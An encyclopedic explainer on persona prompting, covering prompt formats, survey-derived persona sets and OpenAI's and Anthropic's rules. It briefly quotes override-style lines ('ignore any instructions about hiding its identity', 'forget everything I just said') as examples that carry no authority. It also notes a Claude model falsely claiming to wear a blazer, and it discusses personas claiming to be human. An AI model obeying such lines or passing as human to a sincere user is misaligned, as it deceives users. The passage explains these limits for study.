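# Persona prompting: assigning demographic identities and values to language models

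## What assigning a persona to a chat model means

Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. A political scientist might put "You are a lifelong Republican" before a survey question, and a software company might tell its support chatbot to sound like a cheerful mechanic. The person, role or character described is the *persona*, and the text that assigns it is the *persona prompt*. This prompt adds a few words to the model's input, which changes the text the model produces but not its program or stored numbers.

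### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles and forum threads. They run it over a very large collection of these documents and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given only a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, as if continuing an exam.

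To predict human writing well, a language model needs some representation of the people who write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama. To continue it well, a model has to capture how Obama talks and what he tends to argue. The essay compares the base model to an author who must work out the psychology of many characters. The model therefore already has a very wide range of voices from which a persona can be formed before anyone trains it to be helpful.

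Turning a pretrained language model into a chat model takes a format and more training. The format is a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant". Software inserts the user's question, and the model predicts what the Assistant would say next. The format alone can produce some of the desired behavior. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and others placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Developers then use *post-training*, adjusting the model's parameters again to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

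The *default Assistant* is the character that a chat model shows when nobody assigns it another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured activity inside three openly available models and concluded that post-training steers a model toward this character but "only loosely tethers" it there. This makes consistent behaviour harder for developers to achieve, but it also allows for persona prompting. The name is less settled now that OpenAI's rulebook for its models calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Research on personas developed using the older term.

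### Why one sentence governs a whole conversation

A chat model's input is a list of messages, each labelled with its source. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. The *system prompt* comes before both. It is usually written by the application's developer and gives instructions for the whole conversation. Its name varies by product. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as "custom instructions" on the ChatGPT website, the "system" role in OpenAI's programming interface and a "context" field in Google's PaLM 2. OpenAI (2024) then renamed the application developer's message from "system" to "developer", and by 2025 it was using "system" for messages that the company itself adds. People still commonly call either one a "system prompt".

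For every new reply, the software passes the model the whole list of messages again, starting with the system prompt. The model therefore does not have to remember the system prompt, which is part of the input for the fortieth reply as well as the first. The list also includes the Assistant's earlier replies, so after ten turns of the Assistant speaking as a pirate, the most predictable eleventh turn is also in a pirate's voice.

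Message rank also helps a developer's persona persist. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, ranks developer messages above user messages, and a later message cancels an earlier one only if both have the same rank. A user's passing remark therefore does not automatically undo a developer's persona, which the user may not be able to see. A persona may still be lost when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, because the software then cuts the history and favours the newest and most relevant parts.

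An older Anthropic guide gives a very simple example of a system prompt: "Respond only in Spanish." If a user then writes "Hello, Claude!", the model replies in Spanish and should keep doing so. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends setting a role in the system prompt and adds that "even a single sentence makes a difference".

### One question, three speakers

Suppose someone asks a chat model, "Should our county replace the old river bridge or repair it?" The replies below are illustrations, not actual model output.

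Without a persona, the default Assistant might discuss cost, traffic and the structure's condition, ask whether there is an inspection report, and hold off on making a recommendation.

With "You are a devout rural voter" in the system prompt, the model might reply, "Repair it. My family has crossed that bridge to church for fifty years, and I don't trust the county with the money for a new one."

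A chat model told "You are a civil engineer" might answer a question about a bridge with "What load rating did the last inspection give, and has the river eroded the bed around the piers? If the foundations are sound, a new deck may be enough."

The voter's reply mentions a family, a fifty-year habit and a grudge about public spending, none of which were in the prompt. The model added them based on associations with "devout" and "rural" in its training text, and real devout rural voters may or may not talk like that. The default Assistant could have raised the same points as the engineer, however, so the engineer persona mostly changes which knowledge comes first.

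A model can also adopt a role only partly. Lu and colleagues sorted replies into three grades: full role-play, where the model never mentions being an AI; partial role-play, where it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role; and no role-play, which includes refusals. With roles close to the default Assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, models typically gave partial role-play, for example by introducing themselves as a language model and then offering legal advice.

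### Four kinds of persona

Definitions of "persona" differ in emphasis. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, define it as a role or character describing the personality traits or capabilities that the output should reflect. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as the entity whose viewpoints and behaviours a simulation is meant to reproduce. Personas divide roughly into those used to elicit capabilities and those used to elicit viewpoints.

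An *expert persona* names an occupation or skill. People usually assign one in the hope of better answers, so the test is whether the answers improve. In a 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic promised that the right role could turn a general assistant into a "virtual domain expert".

A *demographic persona* names a group, such as "an Asian person" or "a physically-disabled person". It specifies no opinions, so every opinion in the reply comes from the model's own associations with the group.

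A *value persona* states an outlook, a political position or a temperament, and can leave the demographic group unspecified. For example, to get an extrovert, one team in the personalization survey told the model that it was a very friendly and outgoing person who loves company.

A *fictional character* has a name and its own manner. Gupta and colleagues give the example of Yoda explaining the theory of relativity. The model is meant to stay in character, and Anthropic has advised developers to specify the character's personality, background and quirks. Studies often treat famous real people, such as Muhammad Ali or Fidel Castro, in much the same way.

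Actual prompts mix the kinds. "Rural" describes where the voter lives, while "devout" indicates both membership and conviction. Gupta and colleagues offer "a pro-choice devout Christian", where the stated value conflicts with what a model might infer from the group. They also count "a lifelong Democrat" as a socio-demographic persona, although it would fit at least as well among the value personas. The collection that Luz de Araujo and Roth used includes basketball players, gay people, conservatives and heads of state, so an average effect of "personas" across it combines quite different interventions.

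"A helpful assistant" is also a persona. According to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), system prompts usually define a role, and the paper uses that phrase as its standard example. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore ran two baselines, one with thirty wordings of "helpful assistant" and one with no persona statement. The thirty wordings show how much the output changes when only the phrasing changes, which is useful to know before attributing a difference to a persona's religion.

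### "You are a woman" and "I am a woman"

"You are a woman" gives the model a persona to speak as, while "I am a woman" describes the user and is called a *user persona*. If the person asking about the bridge writes "I am a devout rural voter", the default Assistant still answers. It might mention the detour to church or the effect on county taxes, but it should not claim to be a churchgoer.

When a model speaks as a member of a group, it is simulating that group, and a bad simulation misrepresents the group to whoever reads the results. When a model adapts to a user, it is personalizing its answers, and doing this badly gives the user worse or more patronising help.

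The literature does not distinguish very well between a persona assigned to the model and one describing its user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies and distinguished "I am" prompts, which simulate a user talking to the model, from "You are" prompts, which give the model a role. Yet they classify both as role-play and note that models' responses to the two can overlap. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeat a division of the field into role-playing, in which the model takes a role, and personalization, in which it adapts to a user. They place their own study nearer to personalization, although they used a system prompt to tell the models to speak exactly like figures such as Muhammad Ali, which fits their definition of role-playing.

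A model's persona and a description of its user are easy to confuse, partly because they draw on the same attributes and can appear in the same system prompt. A tutoring product's prompt may say both that the model is a patient teacher and that the pupil is nine years old. The motives overlap too, since Gupta and colleagues introduce persona assignment as a cheap way to customize models for individual users, which means the model's persona is meant to serve the user's needs. Anyone reading a result about "personas" has to check whether the prompt assigned the identity to the model or to the user.

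### Prompting a character and training one

Persona prompting acts while the model is running. Developers can also build a character into the parameters, as they do with the default Assistant. The notation in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the difference easy to see. It writes the model's distribution over possible replies as

$$\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)$$

where $y$ is the reply, $x$ the user's question, $c$ the system prompt and $\theta$ the parameters. A persona prompt changes $c$. Training changes $\theta$. If $s_p(x, y)$ scores how strongly a reply expresses persona $p$, then the expected expression of that persona is

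$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[s_p(x, y)\right]$$

This quantity can be low under the default Assistant's prompt and high when $c$ specifies $p$, even though $\theta$ is the same. So a model that never sounds like a devout rural voter in ordinary use may still do so on request.

Deleting the sentence from the system prompt removes the voter persona, at least in a new conversation. A trained character remains when the system prompt is empty, and removing it takes more training. The two methods can also be combined, with training supplying the content of a character and a prompt telling the model to play it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in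 German, although this training had included no examples of German replies.

### From design personas to one-line prompts

Product designers and marketers have used personas, or profiles of typical users, since the 2000s to keep a target customer in mind, according to Batzner and colleagues. They first based these profiles on interviews, surveys and field observation, which were expensive and gave small samples, and later used social media data. They often failed to check whether the profiles matched the people they were meant to represent, a problem that has persisted with newer methods.

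Dialogue researchers then assigned profiles to machines. PersonaChat, a 2018 dataset, consists of conversations between people who each played a short written profile, and researchers used it to train dialogue systems to talk consistently with such a profile. The profiles were written in the first person, so "I am" described the speaker the system had to play. This probably made it harder for later authors to keep the model's persona separate from the user's.

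Chat models that follow instructions made the special training unnecessary. Askell and others had needed fourteen sample conversations to get a helpful Assistant out of a base model, but a researcher could now assign a persona by writing "You are a" and filling in the blank. Luz de Araujo and Roth put this sentence in the system message if the model had one and at the start of the prompt if it did not.

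Researchers have since applied the design tradition to language models. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, studied 1,500 records of people testing apps and derived nine tester personas that together covered about 95 percent of the records. One persona, for example, works through the core functions in order, and another keeps entering invalid text. Yu and colleagues put these profiles, which would have gone to a design team twenty years ago, into prompts and had the model do the testing.

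### Personification and anthropomorphism

Yu and colleagues call their technique "LLM (large language model) personification". In ordinary English, personification is a figure of speech that gives human traits to something that isn't human. The technical use goes back at least to Gupta and colleagues, who tested whether an assigned identity changes a model's scores on reasoning problems. They usually write "persona-assigned LLMs", but in reviewing earlier work they use "personified LLMs" for models that stand in for people, such as subjects in replications of psychology experiments or members of American population groups. The term is used fairly loosely, since the testers in Yu and colleagues' work have habits but no demographic identity. In research on identities and values, it has the narrower meaning of making a model speak as a person with an assigned identity or set of values.

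Anthropomorphism, an observer's attribution of human qualities to a machine, differs from personification, which is an operation on the model's input. It can happen without a persona prompt, as when a user apologises to a chatbot for keeping it up late. A researcher can also prompt a model to answer as "a devout rural voter" without believing that the model has religious beliefs.

Marks and colleagues think it can be "fraught" to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to a character in the text it generates. On this view, one can say that the voter distrusts the county government, as one would of somebody in a novel, and leave open what, if anything, is true of the model. They also regard the Assistant as a character, and it sometimes describes itself as human. A Claude model running a vending business promised a customer delivery "in person" and said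 it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing on human characters from its training text even when it is playing an AI.

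## How personas are written into prompts, and what providers allow

Persona prompts range from one sentence to many pages. In all of them, the author supplies some facts about a person and the model fills in the rest. The example prompts in this section show how that split changes with the format. They describe an invented woman, Teresa Maldonado, who is 58, Hispanic and Catholic, and lives in the western United States.

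### From one line to a life story

The shortest format is a single sentence. Gupta and colleagues used "You are {persona}", replacing {persona} with a description such as "a religious person". The example in Anthropic's current guide is also one sentence, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." For Teresa, the line might be "You are a Catholic woman." The model then has to fill in her age, country, income, opinions and how often she goes to Mass. The coding prompt also leaves out personal details, but someone asking how to sort a list doesn't need them.

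A one-line prompt can also specify an opinion without describing the person who holds it. OpenAI offers developers this example: "Answer user messages from the point of view of someone opposing affirmative action." The prompt gives the conclusion and leaves the model to supply the reasons. In OpenAI's sample reply, the speaker argues that the policy fights racial discrimination by discriminating on race. Many opponents would give other reasons, which would fit the prompt equally well.

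Authors often add an instruction about how to play the part. After "You are {persona}", Gupta and colleagues told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Their second version began "Adopt the identity of {persona}" and required answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The third began "Take the role of {persona}" and described staying true to the role's characteristics as critical. These instructions push the model to rely more heavily on what it already associates with the label, without adding any facts about the person. The first version extends this to what the person knows and can do, which is reasonable for a lawyer. But if the persona is "a physically-disabled person" and the task is a maths problem, the model has to infer the person's abilities from a label that has nothing to do with maths.

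Gupta and colleagues tried ten persona instructions and kept three that differed in wording and passed a simple test. For the test, they gave the model a detailed persona and asked it about the attributes listed in it. Passing shows that the model took in the description, but not that it fills in what the description leaves out the way real people would.

A prompt can use a name instead of a demographic label. "You are Teresa Maldonado" mentions no group, but a model will probably infer a woman from a Hispanic family, and perhaps a religion. This helps researchers study what a model assumes when the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity. But a name can also suggest generation, social class and country of birth, so researchers can't easily tell which association changed the answer. With a famous person's name, the model can also draw on facts about that person from its training text.

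An attribute list is more explicit, as in "Age: 58. Sex: female. Ethnicity: Hispanic. Religion: Catholic. Region: West." A script can produce thousands of these lists and change one item at a time, which makes them convenient for experiments. But the list gives every item the same weight, so the model has to guess whether the woman described thinks about her faith daily and her region never, or the reverse.

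With a survey record, the prompt also includes the respondent's own answers, for example: "Asked whether people should solve their own problems before seeking help, you answered 'strongly agree'." This gives the model opinions to reason from as well as labels, but it still has to infer answers to questions the respondent wasn't asked. The researcher also has to remove any earlier answer that gives away the new one, or the test will mostly measure copying.

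A persona can be written as a short or long interview. The short form turns a list of attributes into questions and answers ("How old are you?" "Fifty-eight."). This adds no information but presents the persona as someone already talking. The long form is the transcript of a real conversation, including the person's own reasons, digressions and phrasing. For long material, Anthropic advises putting the documents near the top of the prompt, with the question below them, and wrapping each document in labelled tags so the model can tell it from the instructions.

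Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text has no authority of its own. An interview transcript pasted in quotation marks is therefore only information about Teresa, and whoever writes the prompt must add a sentence telling the model to answer as her. If Teresa says "Oh, forget everything I just said" in the transcript, the model shouldn't obey. OpenAI also lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so they can present Teresa's side of the interview as the model's earlier replies. These messages have no authority either, but they give the model an example of her voice to continue.

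The most detailed format is the backstory, a life narrative: "I grew up outside Pueblo, the third of five children. My father drove a truck, and on Sundays he drove all of us to church in it." A page of this specifies many of Teresa's circumstances but may include no opinion about taxes. The truck is a fact if Teresa wrote the story, but if a researcher asked a model to write it from the five attributes above, the truck came from the model's associations with those attributes. The next model will treat the truck as a fact in either case.

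### Building one persona from a survey record

Suppose a survey file contains this record: age 58, sex 2, ethnicity 3, region 4, religion 2, and a 5 on the statement "People should solve their own problems before asking for help." A researcher wants to know how this respondent would answer a question that wasn't on the survey, about opening the public library on Sundays.

The researcher first uses the survey's codebook to turn the codes into words. If region 4 is "West", the prompt should use "West". "California" would be a guess, and a model has much stronger associations with California than with the West as a whole. Similarly, if the respondent chose "Hispanic" from a printed list, the prompt should use that word, even though "Latina" may also fit code 3.

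The stated value needs more care. "You are fiercely self-reliant" turns one tick on a questionnaire into a temperament. It is safer to report what happened, which was that the respondent strongly agreed with a particular sentence. The finished system message might read:

> You are taking part in a public opinion survey. You are a 58-year-old Hispanic woman living in the western United States. You are Catholic. In an earlier survey you strongly agreed with this statement: "People should solve their own problems before asking for help." Answer each question as this person would.

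The user message then asks the question: "Would you support or oppose a small rise in local taxes to keep the public library open on Sundays?" It lists the options (1 for strongly support, 2 for support, 3 for oppose, 4 for strongly oppose, 5 for don't know) and ends with "Reply with the number only." A bare number is easy to count, and asking for one stops the model from writing a paragraph about being an AI. But if the reply is 4, the researcher can't see whether taxes, self-reliance or Sunday Mass led to it.

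Removing the attributes one at a time can show which one affects the answer. If the answer changes when "Your religion is Catholic" is removed, the model was probably reacting to the word "Sundays". The researcher should also ask the question with no persona, and with a persona that specifies almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues used "Human" as the minimal persona and found no significant difference between it and no persona.

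Results also depend on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Gupta and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text. This makes sense for a chemistry question, which has one right answer, but it can badly distort the results of an opinion survey. Suppose that 60 of every 100 women who match this record would oppose the tax. A model that estimated this correctly and always gave the likeliest answer would oppose the tax every time, and the results would leave out the views of the other 40 women. The researcher can instead raise the temperature and ask many times, or ask the model what percentage of such women would choose each option. The second method uses the model to forecast the women's answers instead of having it answer as Teresa.

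Even at temperature zero, Gupta and colleagues got slightly different scores from run to run. They therefore ran each of their three instructions three times, and each accuracy figure they report for a persona on a dataset is the average of those nine runs. A single reply to one wording of the library prompt is very weak evidence.

### Placement, grammatical person and tone

The example above puts the persona in the system message and the question in the user message. Gupta and colleagues did the same, after finding in early trials that the system prompt worked better for inducing personas. In its older guide, Anthropic also told developers to set the role in the system prompt and put everything else in the user's turn, but the guide's two worked examples put the role in the user's turn.

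In a survey script, the researcher writes both the system prompt and the user message, so the choice of where to put the persona doesn't affect who controls it. The choice matters much more in a product, where a customer's next message can replace a persona set in a user message but not one set in the system prompt.

Most persona prompts use the second person ("You are"). Anthropic uses the third person for its default character, suggesting the line "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic" to developers who want the model to identify itself correctly. In research, the third person changes the task slightly. Given "Teresa is 58. How would she answer?", the model has to predict Teresa's answer and can do so without pretending to be her. It could reply "She would probably oppose it", which would break the role-play if the prompt were "You are Teresa." If the prompt uses the first person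 ("I am 58"), the model may assume that Teresa is the user.

Prompt writers also have to decide what to do about stereotypes. An order to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity" comes fairly close to inviting them, since it presupposes that being Hispanic or religious has a nature that determines answers. Gupta and colleagues tried the opposite with ChatGPT-3.5, adding "don't make stereotypical assumptions" and similar instructions, and found them ineffective or impractical. One reason may be that if the whole persona is "a religious person", the model has only its associations with religious people to make its reply differ from the default Assistant's. If it can't use those, it has no basis for playing the persona. More facts about the individual would give it something else to use.

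Sample answers would do that too, and Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It also advises varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Gupta and colleagues left examples out for a similar reason. They wanted to see how the model interpreted the label alone, and sample answers from a religious person would have shown it the researchers' own interpretation. A company building a mascot doesn't have this concern and would do well to include some examples.

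The last choice is how strongly to insist that the model stay in character. In older advice, Anthropic told developers to list situations the character was likely to meet, along with the expected responses. In its example, the system prompt contains the name, duties and professional tone of AcmeBot, a character who works for a technology company. The user message contains set replies, including one for questions about the company's intellectual property. The developer also begins each of the model's replies with the tag "[AcmeBot]", and the model continues from there. Anthropic recommended this technique, called *prefilling*, especially for long conversations, where the model tends to slip out of character.

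From Claude 4.6 onwards, Anthropic's models no longer accept this kind of prefilling, and a request that ends with a half-written reply returns an error. For very long conversations, Anthropic now suggests putting reminders in the user's turn. It also warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models, so capitalised orders such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" can make them overreact. The warning is about when a model should use its tools, but "NEVER break character" is the same sort of order. Gupta and colleagues' third instruction, which includes the phrase "It is critical that", dates from 2023, and a current model may need less emphatic wording.

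### Anthropic's changing advice on roles

Anthropic's view of what a role is for has narrowed. In a 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful way to use system prompts and listed three benefits. A role would keep the model closer to the task and adjust its tone, to "a CFO's brevity or a copywriter's flair". Under the heading of enhanced accuracy, Anthropic said a role could significantly improve performance in complex work such as legal analysis or financial modelling.

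The evidence on the page was a pair of before-and-after examples. In the legal one, a user asks for the risks in a software contract. Without a role, the model calls the agreement "standard" and its terms typical. With "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company" in the prompt, it points out serious problems, including a $500 cap on damages, and advises against signing. The role may not account for all of this difference, because the second prompt also explains that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. Anyone, whatever their job title, would be more alarmed by a $500 cap if they knew the whole company depended on the software.

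The financial example has the same flaw. The version with a chief financial officer also mentions a board meeting and investors who want fast growth but worry about spending, and it includes an instruction to flag concerns. The examples therefore show only that a more detailed prompt produced a fuller answer. A fair test would have given both prompts the same background and request, and changed only the role.

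Anthropic's 2026 guide covers roles in a few lines and a code sample. Anthropic writes there that setting a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", but doesn't promise accuracy. Much of the surrounding advice is about context, such as treating the model as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the company works and explaining the reasons behind instructions. For the contract, this would mean telling the model what the software is for and which terms the company can't accept, which would make the General Counsel role optional.

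Anthropic gives no reason for the change and hasn't said that the old claim was wrong. But a developer who adds an expert persona hoping to make answers more accurate can no longer cite that passage in support.

### What OpenAI lets a persona change

Providers also limit personas through published rules on what developers and users may have a model do. OpenAI announced the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The Model Spec states how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits they do not yet fully follow it.

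In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with an earlier version and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version, which explains the ranking with examples, is therefore still a fair guide to it, although OpenAI has made other revisions since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, which matters for companion characters.

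OpenAI sorts its rules by who can change them. Nobody can change *root* rules. Only OpenAI can change *system* rules, and it may vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers can override *developer-level* defaults. Developers and users can both override *user-level* defaults with an explicit instruction, and *guidelines* with just a hint. The rule against swearing is a guideline, so someone who asks for a realistic pirate will get swearing without having to request it.

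The model should answer contested moral questions without taking a side, but this political neutrality is a user-level default, so a persona can override it. If a developer has assigned the viewpoint of someone who opposes affirmative action, the correct answer to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" is "No", followed by an argument, and OpenAI marks a neutral reply as a violation. A user can get a similar result by asking for role-play, where the model should comply without imposing an objective point of view. According to Constantin, the 2026 version still lets the model take a side when asked.

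A model prompted to oppose affirmative action can be a debating partner for a user who requested one, but a user who didn't, and who can't see the developer's message, hears one side of the argument from what looks like a neutral assistant. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instructions, but generally allows them. It relies on its separate usage policies, which forbid some kinds of intentional deception, and can act against the developer's account. It is stricter where people expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT, where the model must not let outside customization introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

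Honesty is also a user-level default. In OpenAI's example, a developer builds a bot named Fred on GPT-4, doesn't want customers to know, and tells the model to deflect questions about it. A user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4 and orders it to ignore any instructions about hiding its identity. The approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The user's order fails because the developer outranks the user.

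Fred conceals which model it is but still calls itself a bot. Teresa is a harder case because she is supposed to be a 58-year-old woman. A user who asks her, "Are you a real person?" may be playing along with a story or may sincerely want to know. Only an explicit instruction can override the honesty rule. Under that rule alone, "You are a 58-year-old woman" shouldn't be enough to let the model tell a user who sincerely asks that it is human, and the developer would have to explicitly tell it to do so. Even then, OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

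Whatever the persona and whoever gives the instruction, OpenAI prohibits its models from helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, child abuse, terrorism or mass surveillance. Mowshowitz found these limits unchanged in 2026. A thriller writer can have the model play a rogue biologist, for example, but the model still may not give a working method for making a biological weapon.

The 2026 text also contains a root-level rule for models that take actions. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. This matters for personas such as the app testers described earlier, which enter invalid text to see what breaks. For example, a model playing a fictional, careless customer should still treat the orders it cancels as real.

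Mowshowitz contrasts this system of ranked rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the two companies have moved further apart. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped two sections describing the default character, "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI classed the cuts as style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Both sections had been user-level defaults, so developers could already assign a persona with the opposite traits. The cuts affect the character users meet when nobody has assigned a persona.

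## Which identities and values are assigned

Researchers who assign personas usually specify gender and age, often race or political views, and seldom disability or social class. Most of the evidence comes from a review by Batzner and colleagues of 63 peer-reviewed studies from January 2023 to April 2025. They searched the proceedings of leading conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction for "persona" in titles and abstracts, and kept full papers that reported experiments on at least one pretrained large language model. Two of them screened every paper.

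One author drafted a codebook of what to record, based on a random selection of the papers. Four authors then coded the same subset independently and rewrote the categories they had disagreed about. Two researchers coded each paper with the final version. The search probably missed much work in political science and marketing, where researchers publish in other venues and often call their personas "silicon samples". The counts therefore represent AI conference papers better than research on persona prompting as a whole.

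### The attributes researchers choose

Batzner and colleagues sort personas into five types. Two are "I am" and "You are" prompts. A third states a preference, such as loving Disney World, and a fourth consists of rows of survey data, such as "Age: 73" and "Openness: Extremely High". In the fifth, the researcher infers the persona from real conversations, though most such studies used modified versions of PersonaChat, whose speakers were playing written profiles rather than speaking as themselves.

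A second count, from *Using AI for User Representation* by Salminen, Amin and Jansen, covers 83 prompts from 27 articles in which researchers used language models to create or apply user profiles for design work. The table shows how many studies or articles named each attribute.

| Attribute | Batzner and colleagues (63 studies) | Salminen and colleagues (27 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 11 |
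| Age | 19 | 16 |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | race 1, ethnicity 2 |
| Political views | 16 | ideology 1, party 1 |
| Education | 14 | 3 |
| Religion | 12 | 1 |
| Economic status or income | 5 | 5 |
| Disability | 5 | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | 0 |

Thirty of the 63 studies name no demographic attribute in their main text. Gender appears in about three quarters of the other 33. The design prompts seldom mention race, but 12 of the 27 articles have the model supply a name. When a model names a fictional customer, the name usually suggests an ethnicity that the prompt didn't specify.

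The attributes a persona needs depend on the people it is meant to represent. Age and gender may be a reasonable start for a general population, but a simulated diabetes patient also needs a treatment history. Many studies are vague about whom they target. Batzner and colleagues found that 27 studies (43 percent) targeted an undifferentiated "general population", 25 percent targeted users of a particular platform, and 5 percent targeted healthcare populations such as diabetes patients. Only 22 (35 percent) explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

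About half the studies reused an existing persona dataset, either unchanged (33 percent) or with minor changes (16 percent), so one team's choice of attributes can shape many later papers. Sixty percent used wholly artificial interactions, for example telling the model to suppose that a person is politically liberal and opposes military expansion, which is rarely how ordinary users introduce themselves.

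Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six headings: application, population, data source, ecological validity (whether the experiment resembles real use), reproducibility and generalizability. Researchers using it would define the task and the target group, explain where the personas came from, and release the complete set instead of a few examples. They would also say how their own backgrounds might have influenced the design, which none of the 63 papers did. The checklist would make it much easier to see what a study had left out, but researchers would still choose which attributes to assign.

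### What the persona sets contain

The simplest sets are lists of single labels. Gupta and colleagues' list, for example, includes "an Asian person", "a religious person" and "a lifelong Democrat". Only the label changes between prompts, so a researcher can attribute consistent differences in the answers to the label.

Other sets combine each label from one list with each label from another. Five racial labels and three genders make fifteen personas, and a researcher can check whether "a Black woman" changes the answers in ways that "a Black person" and "a woman" don't. But each added list multiplies the number of personas, so seven age bands bring the total to 105, and four levels of education bring it to 420.

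Persona sets drawn from surveys avoid this problem by using only combinations of attributes that occur in real people. *German General Social Survey Personas* (Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues, 2025) presents one persona for each of the 5,246 people who took part in Germany's General Social Survey in 2023. Each persona includes a core set of demographic attributes: sex, age, region, urban or rural home, education, income, nationality and occupation.

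The survey has hundreds of other variables, and Rupprecht and colleagues ranked them by how well they predict the rest. For each of 406 variables, they trained a classifier to predict it from the other 405 and recorded the ten most useful predictors. They then added up the scores to rank 380 variables. Opinion on letting people from outside the EU immigrate to work came first, followed by willingness to voice political opinions to friends and at work. The ranking excluded the core demographic attributes, so it doesn't show that attitudes are more informative than demographics.

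Even a large survey doesn't ask every participant every question, so personas lack some attributes. A persona that could have all 380 ranked attributes has 242 on average, and when the set allows sixteen or more, no persona has all of them.

The German set comes as structured data and as prose that a model wrote from the data. Rupprecht and colleagues checked 80 of the prose versions and judged 69 accurate, but small shifts in meaning are easy to miss. In their illustration, a woman's record includes the view that immigration by non-EU workers "should be unrestricted", while in the prose she is "in favor of allowing immigration", which is also true of many people who want limits on it.

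Other survey-based persona sets vary widely in detail. Rupprecht and colleagues describe PERSONA, a set of 1,586 synthetic people built from US census data with 31 variables. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds digital twins from Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. It has 38 demographic items and 728 other questions available to describe each person, and it holds back another 183 questions for testing. Existing surveys also cost little to use, whereas one team that Rupprecht and colleagues cite paid 1,052 people up to $100 each for an hour-long interview.

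The largest sets of personas are machine-generated. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built Persona Hub by showing a model web pages and asking who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each text. For example, a clinical guideline on injections produced a pediatric nurse. They then asked the model who was close to each persona, and repeated this for six rounds to add people who rarely come up through web text, such as a child or a beggar. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas and initially released 200,000 of them.

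Most of these descriptions are only one or two sentences long, and the published examples mainly cover jobs and interests. The model sometimes adds a gender. It produced a mathematics enthusiast called "she" from a linear algebra text and a physicist called "he" from a superconductivity paper, although neither text mentions its reader's gender. Ge and colleagues point out that a billion personas equals about 13 percent of the world's population, but this doesn't make the personas representative. They wanted variety for generating training data, such as maths problems, and didn't sample the personas from the population.

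*MatrAIx* (2026) presents 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, with a schema of 1,290 dimensions. A curated set of one million is available to researchers. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) presents a commercial set of about a million buyer personas, with roughly five million search queries that such buyers might type.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that one reason to generate synthetic people is that real datasets are fragmented. A census may record income and household size but not political opinions, while an opinion poll may do the reverse, so neither shows how often a particular income, household size and opinion occur together. *MatrAIx* samples its synthetic records using explicit dependencies and compatibility rules. These rules can exclude impossible combinations, such as a nine-year-old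 surgeon, but they can't establish the number of self-reliant Catholic women with low incomes if no source has measured it.

### How a value becomes a prompt

Surveys already provide short labels for age or region, but to assign a value, the prompt writer has to choose a theory of what people care about and then turn a score into words.

Political labels are the shortest way to assign values. The template for American voters in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes "Ideologically, I am" and "Politically, I am", each completed with the respondent's answer. It also includes church attendance and how the respondent feels when seeing the American flag. The German template uses the respondent's position on the left-right scale, strength of party attachment, and views on immigration and income differences.

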